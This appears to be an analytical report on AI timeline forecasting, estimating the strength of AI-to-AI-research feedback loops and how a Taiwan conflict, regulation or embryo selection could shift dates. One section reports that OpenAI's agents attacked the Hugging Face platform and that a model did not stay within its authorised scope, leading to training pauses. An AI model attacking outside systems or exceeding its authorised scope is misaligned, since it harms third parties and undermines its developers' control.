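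The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) tested this equation by running it backwards in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It implied that AI progress was already 66 per cent faster than in 2022, although one of the model's two main forecasters had put the gain to algorithmic progress from AI tools at only 3 to 30 per cent. The forecasters had set the starting multiplier to 1.1 and assumed that this meant a gain of 10 per cent so far, but the equation gave values well below 1 for earlier years. titotal calculated that for the multiplier to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start of the forecast, it could rise to only 1.17 by the time the superhuman coder arrived, which would be hardly any acceleration.

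The model could also produce an early date without any feedback from AI to AI research. Each forecaster gave about 40 per cent probability to a version in which every doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length. The multiplier for AI's help then made the date earlier still.

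Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of titotal's corrections and paid a $500 bounty for them. They had not looked closely at the criticism of the feedback equation, which mostly concerned a version they had since updated, and they thought the size of the speed-up still seemed reasonable. They also argued more broadly that a forecast has to include important factors even when there are no data to test them. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data. On the feedback link, titotal's standard seems fair, because the equation contradicted one forecaster's own beliefs about the past.

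The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) dates the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it assumes smaller research speed-ups before then. It separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. Once AI has automated coding, the supply of compute for experiments limits research, and better taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, the loop from AI to AI research can sustain itself through taste alone. With Lifland's estimates, this happens in 38 per cent of simulations. The median simulation takes five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence, but Lifland's own median is two years, because he also considers factors outside the model.

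METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as one skill. It therefore leaves out the later stage in which superhuman taste speeds up research further, so progress after automation could be faster than it predicts. The note suggests that direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research would narrow the forecast more than time horizons do.

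### What the available numbers imply

Cunningham and colleagues estimate each link separately. The table gives these estimates as elasticities, with capability defined as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Link | Elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to algorithmic efficiency | About 1 | Both have roughly tripled each year |
| Algorithmic efficiency to capability | About 6.5 | ECI scores and training compute across models |
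| Capability to research effort | About 0.09 | Speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff |

The first two elasticities multiply to 6.5, so the loop gain exceeds one if the third is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means one extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

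To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Researchers had then found no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card (a technical and safety report) of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about four times. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The loop gain is then 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6.

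The fourfold speed-up is the weakest number in this calculation. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the 2025 trial that found AI slowed experienced developers down, the developers believed it had sped them up. The calculation also combines a survey about one model with the ECI score of another, and it treats a speed-up in engineers' work as an equal speed-up in research, although labour is only one input to research.

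The next table shows how much these choices matter. Its first two rows use the range from METR's survey of technical workers, spread over the same 16 points. The last column assumes research effort has an elasticity of one third with respect to labour.

| Reported speed-up | Gain per ECI point | Loop gain if research speeds up equally | Loop gain if labour's elasticity is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
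| 2× | 4% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4× | 9% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the chain's strength without surveys. A company can get more work from AI researchers by running more copies or by using a better model. Older estimates of this trade-off imply that one ECI point has the same effect as running about 16 to 35 per cent more copies. If the company spends 10 per cent of its research budget on running AI researchers, each point raises total research effort by about 1.5 to 3 per cent, which gives a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2. To reach a gain of one, the company would have to spend more than half of that budget on running AI researchers, and at the low end of the estimates even the whole budget would fall just short.

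No company publishes the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding by AI, but that share is rising. OpenAI reported that its research compute for this work grew a hundredfold in six months. Once the share has passed 1 per cent, it cannot grow a hundredfold again, so that rate of increase has to slow.

The usual growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency already predicts a rise of nearly 18 points a year in Epoch AI's index, compared with the 14 observed. If AI had also been raising research effort by 9 per cent per point since early 2025, the simplest version of the model predicts that the index would be rising by about 30 points a year within a year. The index shows no such acceleration, so AI's contribution to research effort has probably been much less than fourfold, or has come too recently to show.

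#### Why acceleration remains possible

An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose AI multiplied researchers' productivity by 1.2 over the first eight points and by 3.3 over the last eight. The total increase is still fourfold, but productivity grows by 16 per cent per point over the last eight, which puts the recent loop gain at about one. Adjusting for labour's share of research would lower that loop gain to about 0.33, still well above the 0.19 in the table.

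Cunningham and colleagues think the link is probably getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was almost useless to them. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose". They consider the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship, and they think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is too weak to rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

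The other links could weaken, however, especially if new algorithms help only in large training runs. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers get more compute. Automated researchers could then make many discoveries without producing a better model. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a very capable AI can at most double its efficiency by rewriting it.

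### From more code to better models

Coding is the part of the chain with the most data. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads.

A 30 per cent rise in releases for 180 per cent more coding implies an elasticity of about 0.25. At that rate, a fourfold increase in coding would raise finished output by a factor of 1.4, as in the first row of the speed-up table. The comparison is only rough, because "up to 180 per cent" is the largest effect found and AI research differs from ordinary software development. A research team doesn't need the public to download its experiments, but it still has to decide which code to write, check it and wait for results,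 and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps.

Most of the figures for AI companies come from the companies themselves. Anthropic published several in *When AI builds itself* (2026) and in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

| Measure at Anthropic | Change | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8×, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
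| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| AI research "led" by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Staff's speed-up | About 4× | Anthropic's staff |
| Research decisions where Claude did better than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Pace of model improvement | 1.9× since October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's version of the ECI |

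The effect shrinks from eightfold for lines of code to fourfold for staff's estimates of their own speed and 1.9-fold for the pace of improvement. The first two rows are weak evidence about research by themselves, because Claude may write more code than people would have for the same experiment. "Leading" research is a more relevant measure, but people still supervise the work, and Anthropic's models judged which work qualified.

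The results on research decisions are relevant to research taste, which coding figures don't measure. Outside evidence on taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in how AI chooses and carries out research. Models also beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging.

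METR's estimate is the strongest evidence for the loop because it measures the improvement of the models themselves. It also implies a larger speedup in algorithms than in overall progress. If compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency normally triples, algorithms account for only about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute. They would have to improve about three times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. If AI tripled research effort over the same 16 ECI points, the loop gain would be about 0.45.

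This result is hard to reconcile with the steady rise of the best scores on Epoch AI's index. One possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with competitors, partly by using ideas that others had already found. Its best model is now only two points behind OpenAI's. Another is that the acceleration is too recent to show across the industry. METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI, so on the central estimate the part due to AI falls short of a doubling. Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

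Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop is far too weak to cause one. On his reading, OpenAI's models have made no clear gains on the company's real research tasks, though their benchmark scores are much better. If so, the link from capability to research is weaker than the index suggests, because some of the extra points come from skills that research rarely needs. The industry's steady ECI trend also supports him. His argument accounts less well for METR's findings at Anthropic, where models did improve faster, and it does less to rule out a loop that strengthens suddenly once AI can do the remaining tasks.

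The present loop gain is therefore probably between 0.1 and 0.5. The industry-wide evidence supports the lower half of that range, and the evidence from Anthropic supports the upper half.

### Several loops together

AI revenue can also speed up AI development by paying for more chips. Each year, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled and the ECI has risen by 14 points, so revenue has grown by about 8 per cent per point. If better models caused all of that growth and budgets for training compute rose in proportion, this loop would have a gain of about 0.5. Spending on experiments would increase the gain further.

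Adding a money loop of 0.5 would take the total above one if the research loop is 0.6, but not if it is 0.2. However, the trend in training compute already includes the money loop, so the loop would justify an earlier date only if it made compute grow faster than before.

The same loop through the whole economy is still weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine-tenths said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three.

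In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. This shows that modest automation elsewhere can matter when feedback loops reinforce one another. The simulation does not predict when software research will be fully automated, which is the hardest part of the forecast.

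Companies can also speed one another up. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates a "reproduction number" for AI progress, like the one that describes whether an epidemic grows. It is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. Like the loop gain, it has a threshold of one. The feedback includes only improvements that survive testing and reach the next model, so a company where AI writes good code that nobody has time to review may have a low number.

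When companies share discoveries through papers, products and staff who change jobs, the industry can pass the threshold even if no company does so alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from each other's. Their combined number is then 1.1. Adding this effect in full to Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.6 would double-count part of it, because their estimate of algorithmic progress covers the whole field and so already includes some of what companies learn from one another.

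### How long each pass takes

Ord points out that the loops in AI research have very different generation times. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and plan its work, in seconds. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out soon unless the slower loops also advance.

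Delay matters little when the loop gain is low, because most of the benefit arrives in the first few passes, but it matters far more when the gain is above one. With a gain of 1.2, a push grows to about 7 times its original size after two years if each pass takes six months, and to about 470 times if each pass takes one month. These figures assume a constant gain, which no real loop would keep for that long.

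Extra chips and researchers cannot remove the limit on growth set by development delays. In Burtsev's model, an improvement with a reproduction number of 1.5 can grow by at most 50% during each development cycle. With six-month cycles, the limit is 2.25-fold a year, however much research a company does. Shortening the cycle to three months would raise it to about fivefold a year.

Ord thinks a likely path has several phases. Progress is exponential while people do most of the research, then speeds up as AI takes over and generation times shrink. Once generation times can't get much shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it finally levels off as improvements run out. Accelerating growth doesn't have to make capability infinite, though a forecaster who saw only the second phase might expect it to. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising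 by 10 points a month, capability would still be finite at every date.

We can't tell from today's measurements which path AI will follow, because the loop gain can later cross one in either direction. Burtsev adds that the gain may pass one before anyone notices faster progress, and that a large increase in compute can speed up progress without strengthening the loop. Ord would therefore like AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training that rewards models for correct answers.

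A finite speedup would also matter for a practical forecast. If AI made research only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take one year.

### What the loop could do to a date

Past trends already include the effect of AI on AI research, so a forecaster should adjust them only for a change in the loop gain. The table shows the effect of the multiplier 1/(1 − loop gain) on a milestone that is five years away on a trend fitted when the gain was 0.2.

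| Loop gain | Pace compared with the trend | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2 | 1× | 5 years |
| Rises to 0.4 | 1.3× | 3 years 9 months |
| Rises to 0.6 | 2× | 2 years 6 months |
| Rises to 0.8 | 4× | 1 year 3 months |

These are the shortest waits, because they assume that the gain rises today and takes full effect at once. If the pace doubled two years from now, the milestone would arrive after three and a half years. A high estimate of the present gain does not by itself justify an early date. If the gain was already 0.6 during the period the trend data cover, a rise to 0.8 would only double the pace.

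The milestone must also depend on the skills the loop improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI companies can train models most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. A loop could therefore speed up progress in coding and mathematics but not in messier work, such as managing a client's project. Discoveries in the narrow fields might later help with the rest, for instance if AI found a way to learn from far fewer examples. Until then, the date for most remote work would move less than the table suggests.

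Forecasters disagree about how likely a large change is. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. If the loop gain started at 0.2, it would have to rise to about 0.73 to triple the pace through this loop alone. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Runaway progress could be much less likely than that, because an AI could build its successor without human help even if each improvement were harder than the last.

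## How far could war, regulation or human enhancement shift the date of advanced AI?

Many indirect mechanisms besides AI's help with its own development could change the date of advanced AI. In 2020 Kokotajlo listed 47 developments that might happen before advanced AI, in six groups: inputs to AI, technical tools, human effectiveness, attitudes towards AI, precursors of advanced AI, and shifts in the balance of power. He marked 31 as possibly affecting the date, including a large war, genetic engineering and the sudden loss of an important site such as a chip factory. He marked a convincing real-world failure of AI alignment as relevant only to safety research and policy, although such failures have since caused companies to pause training.

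Kokotajlo built the list's random scenario generator because people who imagine a future usually start with a striking scene and invent a past to justify it. Some futures it produced from his own probabilities were so strange that he decided those probabilities were too high. The generator's default probabilities are not serious estimates, since he spent only a few seconds on each.

Because the generator treats the items as independent, it can combine contradictory ones, such as dramatic improvement and stagnation in computing hardware. If a user gives each a 40 per cent chance, 16 per cent of the generated futures contain both. The generator also produces too few futures in which one event makes another more likely. Suppose a large war has a 10 per cent chance, the loss of a major chip factory has a 5 per cent chance, and a war would raise the chance of losing the factory to 40 per cent.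 Both events should then occur in 4 per cent of futures, but the generator includes both in only 0.5 per cent.

The events on the list also depend on the date they are supposed to help predict. Kokotajlo points out that if scientific stagnation slowed AI research, the other events would have more time to happen before advanced AI arrives. Generating five years at a time handles this better, because he also used a random number to decide whether advanced AI had arrived in each year.

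### The dates that forecasters give

Whether war, regulation or human enhancement has time to take effect depends on when advanced AI would otherwise arrive, and current forecasts of that date differ by more than twenty years. The table draws on the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, Metaculus's list of AGI questions as of July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

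| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Another part comes from the condition in the last two rows, that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that an 80 per cent chance, so a conditional median of 2050 implies only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

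### Conflict over Taiwan

This chain has few links. A conflict would stop chip exports from Taiwan, developers would get fewer chips, and training compute would grow more slowly.

The dependence on Taiwan is very high. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says that Taiwan makes 97 per cent of the world's high-end chips (徐, 2026, *美財長點名台灣！全球97%高階晶片在台製造 示警戰略脆弱性*), though this is a politician's figure and depends on what counts as high-end. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026) reports that TSMC already makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona for Nvidia and Apple. A second Arizona factory should begin volume production of more advanced 3-nanometre chips in late 2027. TSMC has committed $265 billion to the site, but even when all ten factories are finished, about 70 per cent of its most advanced capacity will still be in Taiwan.

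US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent aims to make 35 per cent of advanced chips in the United States by the end of Donald Trump's term, according to IANS's *US must de-risk China trade*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* casts doubt on whether American factories will make a difference soon enough, partly because of labour and water shortages. Nvidia's newest AI platform also relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, so chip factories are not the only bottleneck.

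#### What would happen to computing power

A war that halted chip production in Taiwan would leave the chips already in data centres elsewhere untouched. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the computing power sold each year is growing 2.5-fold. At that rate, the past year's sales make up 60 per cent of everything sold so far. If factories outside Taiwan could replace a tenth of the past year's sales, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow by 6 per cent in the next year, instead of the 150 per cent expected if the trend continued. If they could replace three-tenths, it would grow by 18 per cent.

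The largest training runs could keep growing for a while if a company devoted more of its chips to one run or a government pooled several companies' chips. But this would leave developers less computing power for experiments and customers, and the pooling could not last long.

The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives two estimates of how long a disruption would last: 20 months for other manufacturers to catch up with TSMC, or perhaps 15 years with world microprocessor production at the level of the early 2000s. Epoch AI's lead time of four to five years for a new chip factory lies between them. Matching TSMC's technology would not be enough to replace its output, so 20 months is probably too short if the factories are destroyed.

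To convert a disruption into a delay, suppose that a milestone is five years away and a conflict begins in two. Before the conflict, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples. If compute then stops growing for T years while algorithms improve at the old rate, the delay is:

T × ln 4.5 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5) ≈ 0.58 × T

The formula works as long as compute starts growing again before the milestone is reached. If the disruption lasted long enough, algorithms would improve enough to reach the milestone without more compute.

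| Compute stops growing for | Delay if algorithms keep improving | Delay if algorithms stop too |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 6 months |
| 20 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 4.5 years | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 15 years | 4.1 years | 15 years |

The truth should lie between the last two columns, because researchers could still run experiments on their existing chips but would soon want more. The first row could describe a short blockade that leaves the factories intact.

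#### How likely is a conflict?

Traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030, according to the same essay. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a lower figure, 10 per cent for 2028, in response to *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). On a related question, a smaller group put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40 per cent by 2030 and 70 per cent by 2035.

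US intelligence agencies reported in March 2026 that China's leaders had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification (The Straits Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). In October, American officials still thought an invasion before 2028 was unlikely (The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, 2026). They thought the danger could rise afterwards if Taiwan's governing party won the 2028 election.

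If 2027 passes without an invasion, Manifold's figures imply a chance of about 19 per cent for the following two years (15 of the remaining 78 percentage points). A reasonable estimate for a conflict that cuts off chips before 2030 is therefore 20 per cent, with a range from 10 to 40. If such a conflict would delay the milestone by two and a half years on average, the expected delay across all outcomes is six months, although there is an 80 per cent chance of no delay.

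Forecasters should check whether their starting date already allows for war. Trends in compute come from years when Taiwan exported chips freely, so they don't include the delay a war would cause. A Metaculus forecast should include the risk, because its forecasters try to account for everything that could affect the date. The essay criticizes most AI forecasts for considering a war over Taiwan only as a result of the AI race, and reports finding no recent work on how a conflict would affect AI. One attempt, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, considers two dates for the destruction of Taiwan, but the earlier one, March 2026, passed without an invasion.

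AI progress could make a conflict more likely. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles alone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that China might try to slow American AI if its leaders thought a breakthrough was near. Disruption would then be most likely if AI were progressing very fast. The essay expresses less confidence that AI will be the cause, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that China wanted Taiwan long before AI made the island's chips so valuable.

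Wars can also speed up AI research. Kokotajlo's list includes the possibility that a large war would lead governments to prioritize military AI. More money could improve algorithms, but it would not quickly replace chips lost to the war. A war that doesn't disrupt the chip supply would probably have little effect either way. Epoch AI expects even a prolonged conflict in Iran to have little effect on the growth of computing power unless it escalates dramatically.

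### From AI incidents to pauses and laws

Part of the second chain has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and developers responded with several pauses over the next ten weeks.

| Response | Known length | What it delayed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment | Two weeks | Improvements to its latest models |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | A new model's capabilities |
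| Anthropic paused riskier training environments | Several weeks | Some kinds of training |
| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | Until it has more safeguards | Capabilities and internal research |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No new release date | Public access |

Axios reported the first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the start date of the large run. If OpenAI put that run on hold on 20 July, when it traced the attack to its own agents, the hold lasted less than six weeks. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI after further incidents.

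Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI cancelled a planned October release because GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The model already existed, so shelving it changed when customers could use it, not when OpenAI had developed its capabilities. The cancellation should therefore push back forecasts of AI's use in the economy but hardly change forecasts of what AI can do.

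A delayed release could still slow later development, because the company loses revenue and evidence from customers and might then spend less on the next model. But the September pause affects research more directly. AI agents need tools to write and run code, so when tool use stops, the company also loses its best models' help with its own work.

#### How much delay has this caused?

The August pause lasted two weeks, so it delayed OpenAI by at most two weeks, and probably by less, because other research continued and a company that keeps installing chips during a pause can use more of them afterwards. Kokotajlo lists this kind of reserve as "hardware overhang", meaning computing power that is ready to use as soon as the software is.

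A pause at one company delays the frontier even less, because its competitors keep working. OpenAI's best model was two points ahead of Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September, and the top score rises by 14 points a year. If OpenAI stopped completely and Anthropic continued at that pace, Anthropic would catch up after about seven weeks. A longer pause would put OpenAI behind without delaying the frontier any further.

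The frontier slows for longer only if the other leading companies pause too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the general aim. But agreeing with the aim is easier than pausing. In February Anthropic had narrowed its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, so that the promise no longer applies when the company lacks a significant lead over competitors, as Transformer (2026) reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

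#### From company pauses to law

Alarm has so far produced little binding law. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump promised at the time never to "stifle" AI. In Europe, a law that took effect the same month as the Hugging Face attack postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

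A law that restricted training could nevertheless delay advanced AI much longer than the pauses have. Halving the growth of training compute for two years would delay the same five-year milestone by seven months if algorithms kept improving at the old rate, or by a year if they slowed in proportion. The effect would also depend on which countries adopted the law. The Council on Foreign Relations says that people generally measure America's lead over China in months. A purely American law might therefore delay the frontier only by the length of that lead, unless Chinese developers also slowed because they had fewer American models to learn from.

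The chance of a law limiting AI training is the least well-supported number in this estimate. Serious incidents happened in 2026 and companies responded within weeks, but none led to binding limits on training. A 20 per cent chance of effective limits by 2030 is a guess, and anything from 5 to 40 per cent seems defensible. A 20 per cent chance of a one-year delay gives an average shift of about two and a half months. Further company pauses are close to certain and might add another month.

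Trends that include August and September 2026 already contain a little of this effect. Forecasters should adjust further only if they expect pauses to become longer or more frequent. Lifland and colleagues' forecast needs a larger adjustment because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### From embryo selection to faster research

The third chain runs from genetic selection to more capable researchers and then to faster discovery. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated the average IQ gain from choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. They assumed that the predictions for a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The average gain from choosing among *n* embryos is then 7.5 points multiplied by the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

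| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

Choosing from 100 embryos instead of 10 adds only seven IQ points to the gain. The table also assumes much better genetic prediction than scientists have achieved since. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated that, with the genetic scores then available, the top-scoring embryo would average only about 2.5 IQ points more than its siblings.

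Polygenic scores have improved, but they predict less well within families. In *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied three million people and built a score that explained 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in years of education. Only about half of the score's association with education remained after they accounted for the parents' genes, and parents who choose among their own embryos can benefit only from that half.

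A small rise in average IQ can produce a proportionally larger rise in the number of people with very high IQs. About 0.135 per cent of people have an IQ above 145. An average gain of 2.5 points would multiply that share by 1.7, and a gain of 11.5 points would multiply it by 9.5. In a cautious case, parents use selection for 1 per cent of births and those children gain an average of 2.5 points, so each year's births include 0.7 per cent more people above 145. In a generous case, with 10 per cent of births and a gain of 11.5 points, the increase is about 85 per cent.

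Once selected children had been entering research for ten years, their age groups would make up about a quarter of a workforce with forty-year careers. The number of exceptional researchers would therefore rise by 0.18 per cent in the cautious case and 21 per cent in the generous one. If the effectiveness of AI researchers rose by the same percentages, the milestone would arrive two hours earlier in the cautious case and nine days earlier in the generous one, based on the calculation that a 10 per cent improvement would bring it forward by 4.5 days.

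The link from IQ to discovery is the weakest in this chain. The calculation probably overstates the benefit because it assumes that research depends entirely on people above an IQ threshold. But a few extraordinary scientists might contribute far out of proportion to their number.

#### The wait for the children to grow up

Embryo selection is too slow to affect when advanced AI arrives if that happens in the 2030s. A child from an embryo selected in 2027 will be about five at the date Metaculus forecasts for the first general AI system, and children selected over ten years would not all be old enough to work in research until the early 2060s.

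The delay matters less if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right. They give about a 60 per cent chance that AGI will arrive after 2050 or not at all, so selected children might have time to contribute. Research would also probably have slowed by then, so the same improvement would save more time. If effective compute were only doubling each year, the nine days saved in the generous case would become about a month. On these late forecasts, the main objection to the chain is that its effect is small.

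Past trends don't include any effect from embryo selection, because no researcher working today was selected as an embryo for intelligence. Iterated embryo selection could raise intelligence much more than a single round, but the children would still have to grow up before they could contribute to AI research.

Drugs that improved thinking would avoid that wait. Kokotajlo notes that existing "study drugs" such as modafinil don't seem to have sped up science much. Even a new drug that made every AI researcher 10 per cent more effective would save only days.

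### Ranking the three chains

For a milestone expected in about 2031, conflict over Taiwan comes first, regulation second and embryo selection last.

| Chain | Chance of acting in time | Delay if it acts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict over Taiwan | 20% (10–40%) | 2.5 years (1–5 years) | 6 months later |
| Laws limiting training | 20% (5–40%) | 1 year (6 months–2 years) | 2.5 months later |
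| Company pauses | Nearly certain | 1 month (2–7 weeks) | 1 month later |
| Embryo selection | None | – | None |

The top two places in the ranking are uncertain. The least certain number for Taiwan is the length of the disruption, for which the published figures of 20 months and 15 years differ ninefold. If the true delay were a tenth of the central estimate, the average shift would fall from six months to less than three weeks, putting Taiwan behind both laws and company pauses. If the chance of a law were 2 per cent instead of 20, laws would shift the date by only about a week, and Taiwan would be much further ahead.

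Embryo selection stays in last place. Even if its effect on research were ten times as strong, the children would still be too young to do research in 2031. For a milestone in the 2060s, however, a tenfold error could change the shift in the generous case from a month to most of a year, making it comparable to the other two chains.

The chains also affect one another. A law that delayed AI by two years would leave two more years in which a conflict over Taiwan could interrupt the chip supply. A conflict could also persuade governments to take control of AI research, which might slow it further or bring it more money. The averages in the table add up to less than ten months, but these interactions make that total only a rough guide.

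These chains would not explain the 18-year gap between Metaculus's date of 2032 and the institute's expert median of 2050, even if the errors in estimating them were much larger. A 20 per cent chance that a conflict over Taiwan would stop all AI progress for 15 years would move the average date by only three years. Most of the gap must come from disagreement about what counts as advanced AI and how quickly the direct drivers will produce it.

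## How much should an indirect mechanism move a forecast?

The rough estimate for a conflict over Taiwan was an average delay of six months to a milestone expected in about 2031. Two forecasters could accept every number behind that estimate, yet one might add six months to the date while the other might leave it unchanged because nobody has ever tested such a causal chain.

Some writers on forecasting rely on trends and past cases unless data show a mechanism at work. Others follow the best causal model even when it departs from the trend. A third group combines several views and limits the influence of each.

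### Keeping to trends and past cases

Psychologists distinguish an inside view, which predicts an outcome from the details of the case, from an outside view, which predicts it from the results of similar cases. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes one of the experiments behind the distinction. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. Their past record was a much better forecast than their plans, since they said, when asked, that they had finished similar work one day before the deadline.

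The economist Robin Hanson applies the outside view to AI. In a 2008 blog post that Yudkowsky quotes at length, Hanson counted four past jumps in the growth rate, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he predicted that after the next jump, the economy would double every week to a month. Forecasting from past cases can therefore still mean expecting great change.

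Hanson treats inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, with inside views relying on less visible features and longer chains of inference. In *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they rely on untested concepts. New mechanisms are easy to invent, so he wants people to show that a concept works on familiar problems before they apply it to remote ones. By this standard, a forecaster could adjust a forecast for AI's help with AI research, which METR has begun to measure, long before adjusting it for embryo selection.

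In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) turn a similar preference into a general rule that forecasts should be conservative, meaning consistent with everything known about the present and the past. They derive 28 guidelines from the rule and report that 102 of 105 papers with experimental comparisons support the guidelines. *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), their reply to critics, estimates that a single violation increases forecast error by 44 per cent. The people who proposed the rule also assessed the evidence for it, so these figures need an independent check.

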